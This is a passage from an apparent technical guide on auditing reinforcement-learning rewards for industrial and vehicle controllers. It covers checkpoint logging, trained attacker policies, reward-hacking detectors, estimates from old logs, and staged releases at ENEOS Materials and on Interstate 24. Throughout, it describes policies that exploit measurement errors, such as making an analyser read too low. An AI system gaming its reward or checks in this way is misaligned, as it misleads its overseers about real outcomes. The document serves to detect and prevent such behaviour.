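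The paper also reports tests that use the true reward instead of human judgement to compare runs, but these results are less convincing. To score imagined runs with the true reward, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first fitted a translation of it to the same 500 runs they later used to evaluate the method. Those runs came from policies being trained on the true reward, so they may contain little of the behaviour a policy would find by exploiting an error in the learned reward. No one trained a policy on the learned rewards, and no human compared any imagined runs. Some imagined runs may be physically impossible, and it is still unclear whether stakeholders can judge them sensibly.

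For a new plant, the method could help draft a reward with little effort and reveal disagreements before anyone risks a real batch. But if neither language model's output mentions valve wear, no comparison will show that it is missing.

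## Testing the trained policy for reward hacking

Some faults in a reward appear only after a policy exploits them, so an auditor also has to test trained policies, including some trained specifically to look for faults.

### Logging the terms and the outcomes separately

The basic test compares *checkpoints*, copies of the policy saved at different stages of training. Engineers run each checkpoint under the same conditions and log each reward term separately with its weight, the reason each run ended, and several held-out metrics. The auditor then looks for a stretch of training in which the return rises while a held-out metric gets worse.

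The table shows invented averages for an eight-hour shift of a distillation column. The reward subtracts 1 point for each tonne of steam and 0.2 points for each minute the analyser reads above 2 per cent impurity. The table's last two columns are held-out measures.

| Checkpoint | Steam | Minutes off specification (analyser) | Return | Minutes off specification (laboratory) | Valve movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
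| 1 | 88 t | 40 | −96 | 42 | 90 |
| 2 | 84 t | 20 | −88 | 21 | 95 |
| 3 | 81 t | 15 | −84 | 17 | 310 |
| 4 | 77 t | 10 | −79 | 48 | 320 |

The return rises at every checkpoint, so an engineer who looked only at the return would release checkpoint 4. But from checkpoint 3 the policy moves the valves more than three times as often, and the reward doesn't penalise valve movement. At checkpoint 4 the laboratory also finds nearly five times as much bad product as the analyser does. The policy has probably learned to run the column in a way that makes the analyser read too low.

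Because the terms are separate, the auditor can recalculate the return with the laboratory's figures. Checkpoint 4 then scores −77 − 9.6 = −86.6 and checkpoint 3 scores −84.4, so the formula ranks them correctly when its input is right. This suggests that the fault is in the measurement. If checkpoint 4 had still scored higher, the auditor would check the weights first.

A metric can also get worse by chance. If an auditor watches 20 independent metrics, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. The auditor can run the two checkpoints again from new starting conditions and see whether the same metric gets worse again.

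Held-out metrics become less reliable when a team uses them to select checkpoints. A team that picks checkpoints by their laboratory results, for example, will partly favor those that score well because of errors in the test. It therefore makes sense to use some metrics during development and keep others, such as valve wear measured by the maintenance department, for a single comparison before release.

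### What the training record cannot show

Moya and colleagues prove that when the reward comes from an automatic check that accepts or rejects, no method can in general detect hacking from the training record alone. This includes methods that would take much less work, such as looking for a sudden jump in the reward. The record follows the same pattern whether some of the accepted assemblies are faulty or none are, so any alarm based on it goes off just as often in either case.

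No method that uses only this record can guarantee being right more than half the time about whether a given accepted assembly is faulty, even if we know that some are.

The proof assumes that the record contains no information about correctness beyond the check's result. A column's log usually contains more, such as the pressure, but this is evidence of hacking only if someone knows how pressure affects the analyser. A jump in the reward is still a good reason to inspect the product, but it can't establish whether the policy is hacking the reward.

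### Training an agent to exploit the reward

Ordinary training may find an exploit next week or after the next upgrade to the network. Instead of waiting, an auditor can train a second policy, the *attacker*, to find one in a simulator. The attacker's goal is to do as much damage as possible, measured by a held-out metric, without getting a lower return than the policy under test:

attacker's score = damage − λ × max(0, candidate's return − attacker's return)

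The number λ sets how heavily the score penalises a loss of return. Without this penalty, the attacker would learn to ruin the product in ways the reward already discourages.

In this example, the candidate is checkpoint 3, with a return of −84, and damage is the number of minutes the product is off specification according to the laboratory. A policy that uses 80 tonnes of steam and spoils a whole shift's product (480 minutes), all of it registered by the analyser, has a return of −80 − 96 = −176. This is 92 points below the candidate's return, so with λ = 10 the policy scores 480 − 10 × 92 = −440. A policy that uses 78 tonnes of steam and spoils 120 minutes of product, of which the analyser registers only 10, has a return of −78 − 2 = −80. This is above the candidate's return, so the policy incurs no penalty and scores 120. Training therefore leads the attacker towards damage that the analyser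 misses.

The search can find a fault only if the simulator includes it. If the simulated analyser always reports the exact purity, the attacker has no measurement errors to exploit, so the auditor first has to build in plausible ones, such as drift, missed samples and the effect of pressure. The attacker may also find a bug that exists only in the simulator. Such a bug is worth fixing because a policy could learn to exploit it during ordinary training, but it isn't evidence about the real plant.

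A successful attack proves that the reward scores a worse policy at least as high as the candidate, but not that ordinary training would produce that policy. Nearly every usable reward is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, so a thorough attacker will usually find something, and the auditor has to judge how serious it is. One way is to continue training the attacker's policy on the original reward. If the bad behaviour persists or grows, a future version of the controller could get stuck in it, while the danger is smaller if the behaviour quickly disappears. The auditor can also start the attacker from the candidate's network and measure how much training it needs to find the exploit.

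Failing to find an exploit is weaker evidence than finding one. In the motorway merge, small networks never learned to block the ramp, and a small attacker would probably have missed that exploit too. The attacker should therefore have at least as large a network and as much training time as the largest controller the owner plans to use.

### Searching for situations where bad outcomes score well

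To test what a trained policy does, rather than what its reward would allow an attacker to do, the auditor freezes the policy and varies its surroundings. For a car, the auditor could vary the positions and speeds of other road users, the weather and the timing of traffic lights. For a distillation column, the auditor could vary the feed's temperature and composition, or stop an analyser from updating.

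The auditor starts with a few hundred scenarios drawn at random from realistic ranges, and runs both the candidate and a reference policy in each. Comparing their returns within each scenario matters because an empty road gives almost any policy a high return. The two comparisons, of return and of a held-out outcome, lead to different diagnoses:

| | Candidate's return is higher | Candidate's return is lower |
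|---|---|---|
| **Candidate's outcome is better** | The reward works here | The reward undervalues good behaviour |
| **Candidate's outcome is worse** | Possible reward hacking | The policy is incompetent here, or learned the wrong goal |

The search program then makes small changes to the scenarios nearest the bottom left corner, runs both policies again, keeps the most extreme results and repeats. It should also keep adding random scenarios so that it doesn't search only around one fault.

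In the earlier example of a car at a red light, a search that varied only the length of the light would show that the best policy waits when the light has up to about 11 seconds left. When more time is left, it runs the light and gets a higher return than a reference policy that waits. A test set in which every light lasted 10 seconds would not reveal this.

A directed search is valuable because random testing is slow to find rare faults. If one scenario in 1,000 triggers a fault, 1,000 random runs still have a 37 per cent chance of missing it, and it takes about 3,000 to bring that down to 5 per cent. However, a directed search does not measure how often bad scenarios occur on the road. If 40 of 500 searched scenarios went badly, the real rate could be far below 8 per cent, and the auditor needs a separate random sample or traffic records to estimate it.

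### Tracing the behaviour to a term

Once a test has found bad behaviour, the auditor can look for the reward term that causes it by setting a suspected term's weight to zero and retraining. The algorithm, the network, the training time and the other reward weights must stay the same. Suppose a car creeps forward while waiting at junctions, and its reward contains a small bonus for forward speed. If policies trained without the bonus stop properly, the bonus was probably the cause. If they still creep, the bonus may be too small to matter, or another term may reward the same movement. When terms overlap, as distance covered and speed do, the auditor may have to remove both before the behaviour changes.

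Removing a reward term can also cause new problems. A car trained without a collision penalty will presumably crash more, which shows only that the penalty was needed. Without a shaping reward, training may fail altogether, so that the policy learns neither the good behaviour nor the bad.

Results also vary between training runs that use the same reward. If harsh stops per 100 km have a standard deviation of 3 between such runs, and each of two versions of the reward is trained five times, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 3 × √(2 ÷ 5) = 1.9. A fall of 2 harsh stops could therefore easily be chance. For a reward with six terms, removing each in turn takes 35 training runs, including five with the full reward. Removing every pair takes another 75, so it is better to try only the pairs that seem to overlap.

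A test that takes much less work is to edit one suspicious run. The auditor changes only the bad part and compares the returns of the original and edited runs. If the route or traffic also differed, that could explain the difference in return.

The policy trained on the map of Tartu, which steered around stop lines through the oncoming lane, would be a good one to test for reward hacking. As an invented example with undiscounted returns, suppose a similar car earns 2 points for arriving and loses 0.02 for each second, 0.6 for touching the stop line on red, and 0.1 for each second in the oncoming lane. The light will stay red for another 25 seconds.

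| Version of the run | Arrival | Time | Stop line | Oncoming lane | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives around the line | 2.0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| Drives over the line | 2.0 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Waits for green | 2.0 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |

Waiting correctly scores higher than driving over the line, so a check of only those two versions would have found no problem. Driving around the line scores higher than either, because three seconds in the oncoming lane lose only 0.3 points, while waiting loses 0.5. With less than 15 seconds left on the light, waiting would score best, so the auditor should try the edit with several waiting times.

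The edited run has to be physically possible. It's safer to restart the simulator just before the bad part and give the car different commands than to move the car in the recording, because the other road users will also be somewhere else 25 seconds later. If the good version scores higher, the reward is not the reason for this behaviour, and the auditor should look for failed training or a wrongly learned goal.

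### Comparing an unknown policy with a trusted one

All these tests need a measure of the real outcome. When none is available, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* proposes a detector that needs only a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable but not necessarily optimal.

The detector runs the unknown policy five times in the traffic tasks and 32 times in the epidemic task. At regular intervals, it calculates how likely each of the two policies is to choose each action in the state the unknown policy has reached. One way to compare these probabilities is the Hellinger distance. As the paper defines it, this distance equals 1 minus the sum of √(p × q) over all actions, where p and q are the two policies' probabilities for the same action. It is 0 if the policies are identical and 1 if they have no action in common.

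In the epidemic task, for example, the trusted policy might tighten the rules with probability 0.1, keep them with 0.8 and relax them with 0.1. If the unknown policy's probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the distance is 1 − (0.283 + 0.283 + 0.100) = 0.334. The detector repeats this calculation at each interval, and its anomaly score is either the average distance or the range (the largest distance minus the smallest).

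Pan and colleagues tested this on 10 to 23 policies for each of five flawed rewards. One of the researchers had labelled each policy acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, and they excluded unclear cases. The table gives the *AUROC*, the probability that a random problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than a random acceptable one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50 per cent.

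| Task and flaw | Problematic policies | AUROC, average distance | AUROC, range of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed instead of journey time | 7 of 23 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost omitted | 6 of 13 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

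Neither score works well in every case. On the reward that led cars to block the ramp, the average distance is barely better than guessing. The range does better there and in the epidemic task, perhaps because a few very unusual decisions stand out in the range but disappear in an average. The average would be better than the range at detecting a policy that differs slightly at every step. An auditor doesn't know in advance which pattern to expect, and with so few policies, even the better figures are uncertain.

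The paper also reports the best *F1 score*, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged policies that are problematic, with *recall*, the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. For the merge with wrong weights, it is 0.824 with either distance score. An auditor who flagged all ten policies without a detector would get the same score, from a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1. The range also does no better than flagging everything in two other tasks, the bottleneck and the merge with speed measured in the wrong place. In the epidemic task it is clearly useful, with an F1 score of 0.923 against 0.632 for flagging everything. The detector scores all use the threshold that works best on the test policies, which an auditor would not know.

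A detector that compares the trained policy with a trusted one measures how different they are, so it can also flag a policy that has improved. The comparison may also mean little in states that the trusted policy might never reach, such as a long standstill on the ramp. An auditor can set a more realistic threshold by training several acceptable policies and measuring the distances between them. Using the detector's score as a training penalty is riskier, since training would then favour policies that exploit the detector's errors.

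### Stress tests for the reward

Another approach is to change something that should not affect the score and check whether it does. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) call this an evaluator stress test in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The test uses controlled changes to separate real improvement from gains that depend on a weakness in the scoring, such as a bug in the simulated physics. It also checks that each change preserves the substance of the behaviour.

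For a robot that fits connectors, the auditor could halve the simulator's time step. A policy that inserts connectors properly should score about the same. If the score falls sharply, the policy may have relied on how the simulator handles contact between parts. If the reward is based on images, the auditor could move the camera. This would have exposed the hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Choosing these changes takes knowledge of the machine. Shihab and colleagues found that the changes had to be adapted to carry over between reinforcement-learning tasks and language models.

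Shihab, Akter and Sharma report a precision of 78.4 per cent and a recall of 81.7 per cent on 2,156 expert-labelled reinforcement-learning episodes. The paper's revision history is a reason for some caution about these figures. The first version, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), appeared in July 2025 and described a different method. The January 2026 revision changed the title, made the stress test the central method and added 1,200 examples from language models, on which precision was 74.2 per cent and recall 78.6 per cent.

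The paper's first version reported 15,247 episodes, but experts had labelled only 2,156 of them. The researchers counted each of the rest as hacking if at least three of their own six detectors agreed, so those episodes couldn't be used to test the detectors' accuracy. They acknowledged this and calculated precision and recall from the expert labels alone. The revised abstract gives only the smaller number, which describes the evidence more clearly.

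However, both versions report the same precision and recall for reinforcement learning, to the decimal, and the same 54.6 per cent reduction in hacking. Two different methods are unlikely to produce identical results. The stress test may include the earlier detectors, but readers would need to know which method produced these figures before relying on them.

One of the six earlier detectors compared the proxy reward with the true objective, and another checked for a fall in the correlation between them. The other four looked for unusual sequences of actions, impossibly high scores, odd patterns in the reward signal and interference with the reward code. Removing either of the detectors that used the true objective lowered the F1 score from 0.80 to 0.76, while removing any of the others left it at 0.79 or above. Measuring the true objective therefore seems to have contributed most to detection.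 However, a factory that measures the true objective for every batch can compare it with the reward directly and may not need a detector.

The correlation detector raises an alarm when the correlation falls by more than 0.5. It could miss cases like those in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, where the correlation usually stayed high while the policy hacked its reward. One study measured the correlation within short stretches of a run and the other across whole runs, so testing is needed to tell whether the detector would miss such cases.

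Shihab and colleagues also found that hacking emerged gradually during training in 67 per cent of cases, suddenly in 24 per cent (often within 10 to 20 episodes), and came and went in 9 per cent. If vehicle and factory controllers behave similarly, an engineer who saves a checkpoint only once a day could miss some of the hacking. The study used games, grids and simulated robots, so the percentages probably don't carry over to these controllers.

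### What an alarm means when hacking is rare

Experts judged that 21.3 per cent of the labelled episodes involved hacking. A well-tested controller should hack its reward far less often, and the same detector would then have a much lower precision, because false alarms would make up a larger share of the episodes it flagged. Of the 2,156 labelled episodes, about 459 involved hacking, and the detector caught about 375 of them. Its precision was 78.4 per cent, so it must have flagged about 478 episodes in total, including about 103 of the 1,697 without hacking. Its false-alarm rate was therefore about 6.1 per cent.

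The table applies these rates to 10,000 episodes, on the assumption that the detector works equally well when hacking is rare.

| Share of episodes with hacking | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.3% | 1,740 | 479 | 78% |
| 5% | 409 | 579 | 41% |
| 1% | 82 | 603 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 609 | 1.3% |

If one episode in 100 involves hacking, about seven alarms in eight are false. According to the 2025 version, a stricter threshold would raise precision on the labelled episodes to roughly 85 to 90 per cent and lower recall to 65 to 70 per cent. At the same 1 per cent rate of hacking, precision would still be only about 17 to 25 per cent.

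Such a detector can still save a lot of work. At a rate of 1 per cent, an engineer who reviews the 685 flagged episodes finds 82 of the 100 cases, while reviewing 685 episodes at random would find about seven. But most of the alarms are false, so shutting down a plant at every alarm would be a mistake. The detector also misses nearly one case in five, so the absence of an alarm does not mean an episode is safe.

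Counting alarms is also a slow way to compare policies. A policy that never hacks its reward would set off an alarm in 6.1 per cent of episodes, and one that hacks it in 1 per cent of episodes would set off an alarm in about 6.8 per cent. Even if the auditor knew the false-alarm rate exactly, they would need about 4,000 episodes for this difference to reach twice its standard error.

### Estimating results from old logs

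A company may already have years of records from its present controller. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such logs to estimate how a new policy would perform without running it. The usual method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to situations that the new policy would encounter more often than the old one did. If μ_old(s, a) and μ_new(s, a) are the shares of discounted time that the two policies spend in state s taking action a, the weight is

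w(s, a) = μ_new(s, a) ÷ μ_old(s, a)

For n logged runs, the estimated return of the new policy is then

Ĵ = (1 ÷ n) × Σ γᵗ × w(sₜ, aₜ) × rₜ

where the sum covers every step t of every run. The auditor can calculate the new policy's choices in any state, but has to estimate how often it would reach that state.

In the earlier motorway merge example, the ramp was blocked 1 per cent of the time under the reference policy and all the time under Policy B. The weight for a blocked ramp is therefore 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100, and the other weights are 0. The proxy reward for a blocked ramp was 1.2, so the estimated average reward for Policy B is 0.01 × 100 × 1.2 = 1.2. This estimate equals Policy B's true average proxy reward, and it makes the worst policy look like the best one.

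The same thing happens with any flawed reward. On average, the old policy's time shares cancel out:

Σ μ_old × (μ_new ÷ μ_old) × r = Σ μ_new × r

The method estimates the new policy's average r. If r is the proxy reward, the estimate keeps the proxy's fault. An auditor should therefore replace r with a held-out metric from the same logs, such as journey time or laboratory results. With the true reward of −5 for a blocked ramp, the estimate for Policy B becomes 0.01 × 100 × (−5) = −5, which is correct.

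Even then, the estimate may rest on very little data. In 100 independent observations of the reference policy, there is a 37 per cent chance that none shows a blocked ramp, in which case the estimate is 0. One such observation gives −5 and two give −10. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, derive an upper limit on the mean squared error that is proportional to Ψ ÷ n, where

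Ψ = Σ μ_new² ÷ μ_old

Ψ is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies plus 1. Policy A, which turned some jams into flowing traffic, has a Ψ of 1.17, while Policy B has a Ψ of 100. The auditor would need about 85 times as many logged runs for Policy B as for Policy A to get the same limit on the error.

If the old controller never blocked the ramp, no amount of logging is enough. Li and colleagues call such gaps *audit blind spots*. The calculation leaves out any situation that never occurs in the logs. This is especially misleading when every reward is a penalty, as in the distillation column, because the omitted situations then count as zero penalty. A policy that spends half its time in conditions the operators always avoided could appear to have halved its losses. An auditor who has used a simulator to estimate the share of time the new policy spends in each situation can check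 for this by adding up the shares for situations that appear in the logs. If they total 70 per cent, the estimate ignores 30 per cent of the new policy's time.

Logs from conventional controllers often have blind spots because these controllers always choose the same action in the same state. Even years of logs contain no evidence about any other action in that state. Records of human operators are often more useful because people vary in what they do.

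Li and colleagues propose filling the gaps with a limited number of new runs, called *probes*. Their method chooses the probes' behaviour so that the logs and probes together resemble the new policy's behaviour as closely as possible, which means making Ψ small. In the merge example, suppose an auditor has 900 logged runs and adds 100 probes that keep the ramp blocked. The share of time with a blocked ramp rises from 1 per cent to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 per cent. Ψ falls from 100 to 9.2, and the limit on the mean squared error falls to about a twelfth of its previous value. Another 100 runs of the old controller would have lowered that limit by only a tenth.

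An auditor can't start a probe in just any state, because a column has to pass through a series of temperatures to reach an unusual one. The method is therefore limited to behaviour that the machine's dynamics allow. These dynamics aren't known exactly, and where the logs contain no example of an action, the method initially treats every next state as equally likely. It runs the probes in several rounds and updates its estimates after each. In tests on a grid, a simulated lunar lander and a driving task based on recorded Waymo traffic, the estimates were more accurate than those from logs alone or from other ways of choosing probes.

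Li and colleagues still estimate the expected discounted reward. Better probes make that estimate more precise, but the auditor has to supply a measure that reflects the real outcome. There may also be a good reason the old controller avoided a blind spot, so probes on real equipment need the same safeguards as any other trial.

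## Releasing the policy in stages and limiting what it can do

Tests before release can't cover everything a controller will meet in service, and estimates from old logs are weakest for behaviour the old controller never tried. Engineers can reduce the harm from a remaining reward fault by giving the new policy control in small steps. They can also enforce some limits outside the reward, so the policy can't gain a higher score by breaking them.

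A small first release helps mainly because faults take time to notice. Suppose a fault spoils one batch in 20, each production line makes 10 batches a day, and laboratory results arrive after three days. If the new policy runs one line, that line makes 30 batches before the first results arrive, and on average 1.5 of them are bad. With 50 lines, the average rises to 75 bad batches out of 1,500.

### Two valves at ENEOS Materials

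The fullest account of a staged release in a factory concerns a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The column belonged to the chemical company JSR until JSR's rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. Everything known about the case comes from these two companies, from Yokogawa, which supplied the controller, and from a trade article that Yokogawa supported.

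Most of the process was already automatic, but operators still adjusted two valves on this column about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible to reduce the column's need for steam. Rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly changing the outside temperature. The plant's conventional controllers couldn't manage this. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that the company chose the column for that reason, as it did not want to replace controllers that already worked.

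After the project began in August 2020, engineers built a simulator of the column and trained the policy in it. Yokogawa (2022) lists the checks that followed. The engineers ran the policy on past operating data to see whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. They then ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear, they went back to training.

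For six months, operators reviewed the policy's suggestions and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. The policy then controlled the valves directly for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Rule-based limits restricted its actions, the existing alarms and safety systems stayed active, and operators could switch it off. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

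The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for almost a year, while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa reports that the controller used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. According to a footnote, this figure refers to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving for the whole column may be smaller. ENEOS Materials agreed in March 2023 to adopt the controller permanently. By 2026 it had run for more than four years without problems related to the model, according to a company manager quoted by Control Global.

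Each stage could reveal different faults in the reward:

| Stage | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | High-scoring runs that engineers would reject | Outcomes that the simulator leaves out, such as valve wear |
| Past and live data | Bad suggestions in situations that operators know well | How the column would have responded to them |
| Manual entry | Trade-offs that operators refuse to make | The effects of suggestions that operators refused |
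| 35 days of direct control | Harm that builds up over days | Summer weather and slow clogging |
| Four years of use | Seasonal effects and wear | Anything that nobody measures |

Manual entry was probably the best opportunity to find a fault in the reward, because each refusal was a case where an operator disagreed with the policy. If operators keep refusing to let the level fall to save steam, for example, the reward may penalise a low level too little. The reason for each refusal is worth recording, since the operator may be wrong. The companies' accounts don't include the number of suggestions that operators refused.

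Plant staff point out that the policy can operate both valves at the same time, which a person can't do. The six months of typed settings in this stage may therefore not have tested some of the valve movements that the policy made once it had direct control.

Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning. But the companies have not published the reward formula, so outsiders can't tell how much of the good record is due to the reward and how much to the limits around the policy.

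It is also unclear which policy produced the record. The customer story says that a new version with higher stability began operating in April 2022. The 2023 announcement says that the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. Both accounts may be true if they refer to different shutdowns. But if the version changed in April, the 840 hours are evidence about a policy that no longer runs the column.

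### What 840 hours without an event can prove

If events happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the value of λ that makes this probability 5 per cent:

λ = ln(20) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

For 840 hours (35 days), the bound is about one event per 280 hours, or one every 12 days. A controller that produced bad product 31 times a year would have a 5 per cent chance of getting through the 35 days without doing so. A full year without an event would lower the bound to one every four months, and four years would lower it to one every 16 months. The plant manager in the earlier example, who would accept one overload in 90 days, would need about 270 days without an overload.

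Assuming that events are independent and occur at a constant rate favours the controller. The 35 days all fell in one winter, so they provide no evidence about summer. Counting disturbances can be more informative than counting hours. If the feed changed once a day and the policy coped with all 35 changes, the 95 per cent upper bound on its chance of failing at any one change is 8 per cent. If there were only two heavy snowfalls and it coped with both, the bound for a snowfall is 78 per cent.

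The problem is far worse for fatal vehicle crashes because they are rare. To show that a car has no more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without one. Waymo (2026) had counted just over 220 million driverless miles by the end of March. Even with no fatal crashes over that distance, the data would only show a rate of at most one per 73 million miles.

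Showing a modest improvement takes even longer. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles and the car's true rate is 20 per cent lower, the car must drive 8 billion miles before the expected difference is twice its standard error. *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) cites an estimate by Kalra and Paddock that is also in the billions of kilometres.

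Companies can learn more quickly when events are common and differences are large. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer airbag-deployment crashes than human drivers in the same areas, and 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. These are the company's own comparisons, and they presumably combine many versions of its software. The calculation above assumes one unchanged policy, so strictly speaking the count of miles restarts with every update. An auditor can still give the old miles some weight if the new version behaves much like the old one in the same recorded situations.

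### A hundred cars on a Tennessee highway

In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium tested learned speed control on 100 Nissan Rogues in morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. It aimed to save fuel by smoothing stop-and-go waves, in which cars repeatedly brake and speed up. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the reward and, unusually, the earlier versions of it that failed in simulation.

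| Version | Main change to the reward | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalties for the car's own fuel use and acceleration | Cars crashed to avoid further penalties and left large gaps |
| 2 | A point for every step, and a penalty for a gap outside the permitted range | More crashes and large gaps; any fuel the car saved did not help the traffic as a whole |
| 3 | Fuel use of the car and the 24 vehicles behind it | No crashes, and 20% more miles per gallon overall, but the car kept the largest permitted gap |
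| 4 | A small penalty for the size of the gap | Reasonable gaps, and 23% more miles per gallon |
| 5 | A penalty for departing from a recommended speed, in place of the gap-size penalty | Reasonable gaps, and 23% more miles per gallon |

The first version had the same fault as the distance-keeping car in the opening example, which could escape its penalties by crashing. The second measured fuel use for too small a part of the system. The researchers also changed more than the reward between versions. For example, the third had a longer horizon, and the fifth controlled the car differently.

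The deployed reward for each step was

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v\*)² − c₃E − c₄B

Here a is the car's acceleration, v is its speed and v\* is the speed a central server recommends. E is the average fuel use of the car and the vehicles behind it, and B is 1 if the gap ahead is outside the permitted range and 0 otherwise.

On the road, the policy chose two settings for the car's own adaptive cruise control, a maximum speed and a following gap of roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds. It did not control the accelerator or brakes. The carmaker's system still controlled the distance to the vehicle ahead and kept its standard safety functions. After feedback from drivers, the team restricted the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the previous second. The speed setting also had to stay between 20 and 73 mph.

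One of the limits hid a fault in the policy meant for low speeds. In simulated free-flowing traffic, this policy raised fuel economy from 36.9 to 49.2 miles per gallon but slowed the traffic from 71.9 to 52.1 mph. The reward may have penalised slow driving too little, or the policy may have had too little training on open roads. The team used this policy only below 60 mph and trained another for higher speeds. This was sensible, but an auditor should treat the 60 mph switch as part of the controller, because anyone who reused the low-speed policy without the switch would bring the problem back.

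The test week was a staged release. On Monday, five cars ran the learned controller while more than 80 used ordinary cruise control. In the five cars, the team found that the recommended speeds were arriving only as default values, and that the speed setting jumped to 59 mph when a car was standing still. The controller was supposed to work only westbound, but in standing traffic small GPS errors could make a westbound car appear to be going the other way. The team eventually replaced the direction check with one that compared the car's last ten positions with a map.

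More than 80 cars used the learned controller on Wednesday and Thursday, while ten more tested changes for the following day. On Thursday, the server that supplied the recommended speeds responded slowly or not at all because its queries had become too demanding. The team fixed this by storing the results, and all 100 cars ran on Friday. The faults found that week were in the measurements, software and communications, not in the reward formula. A small first stage can easily miss a fault like Thursday's if the fault depends on how many cars are using the server.

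The results are encouraging but preliminary, because nobody knows how the traffic would have moved without the controlled cars. Jang and colleagues used 276 roadside cameras to compare vehicles close behind a controlled car with those farther back. The closer vehicles varied less in speed and used less fuel at any given moment. In Friday's slower traffic, a combined measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 29 per cent lower within 300 metres of a controlled car than between 300 and 600 metres.

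The closer vehicles also drove more slowly on average. Lower speed alone can reduce fuel use per second without reducing fuel use per mile, which the researchers wanted to improve. The 9 per cent energy saving they report comes from simulation.

The trial doesn't establish that smoothing the traffic required a learned controller either. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* notes that the experiment used various control algorithms. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that one Toyota with a hand-written controller reduced speed variance by about 50 per cent in traffic up to 600 metres behind it. The two studies used different measures, so their figures don't show which controller was better.

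The trial was also much too short to test for rare crashes. If the controlled cars moved like the average vehicle in the data, the cameras recorded about 9,000 km of their driving that week. Even with no crashes, the upper bound on the crash rate would be one every 3,000 km.

### Limits that training can't trade away

A large enough gain elsewhere in the reward can outweigh any penalty, so a policy may still learn to take the penalized action. With a *hard constraint*, software checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces any that breaks a rule, however much reward it would earn.

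*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes two such rules for a related controller that commands acceleration directly. The first makes the car brake at 3 m/s² if its estimated time to a collision is 6 seconds or less. For safety, the estimate overstates the car's own speed by 4/30 of that speed plus 1 metre per second. If the car and the one ahead both drive at 30 metres per second, the car therefore brakes when the gap is (4 + 1) × 6 = 30 metres or less, even though the gap isn't shrinking. The second rule makes the car accelerate if the gap exceeds both 120 metres and 6 seconds.

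Engineers also have to decide whether to apply these rules during training. In *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a short-range safety check made learning more efficient because fewer crashes interrupted it. But a policy trained this way has never had to avoid those crashes without the check, so the check has to stay on after release. If engineers add a check only after training, it may steer the machine into situations that didn't come up in training.

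*Constrained reinforcement learning* is useful when the owner can state an acceptable amount of something but not its price. Training looks for the policy π with the highest return J(π) among those whose expected cost C(π) is no more than a limit d. The usual method combines the two in a formula called the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

Here λ is a price that the training program sets. It improves the policy at the current price, then adjusts the price:

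new λ = max(0, λ + η × (C(π) − d))

The step size η controls how fast the penalty weight changes. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it.

Suppose a distillation column loses 1 point for each tonne of steam, and the owner allows an average of 5 minutes outside specification per shift. The column has four ways to run:

| Policy | Steam per shift | Minutes outside specification |
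|---|---|---|
| A | 76 t | 20 |
| B | 78 t | 8 |
| C | 80 t | 4 |
| D | 84 t | 1 |

At a price of 0, the best policy is A, which exceeds the limit by 15 minutes. With η = 0.02, the price rises to 0.3, where B is best. It keeps rising until it passes 0.5, where C becomes best, and then begins to fall. After that it stays close to 0.5, and training alternates between one round of B and three of C. A controller that chose between them in those proportions would average exactly 5 minutes.

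The final weight on the limit is useful for the audit because it equates a minute outside specification with half a tonne of steam. The manager who compared pairs of runs earlier put the figure at 0.15 to 0.3 tonnes, so the limit is stricter than the manager's answers imply. The owner can settle this disagreement before release.

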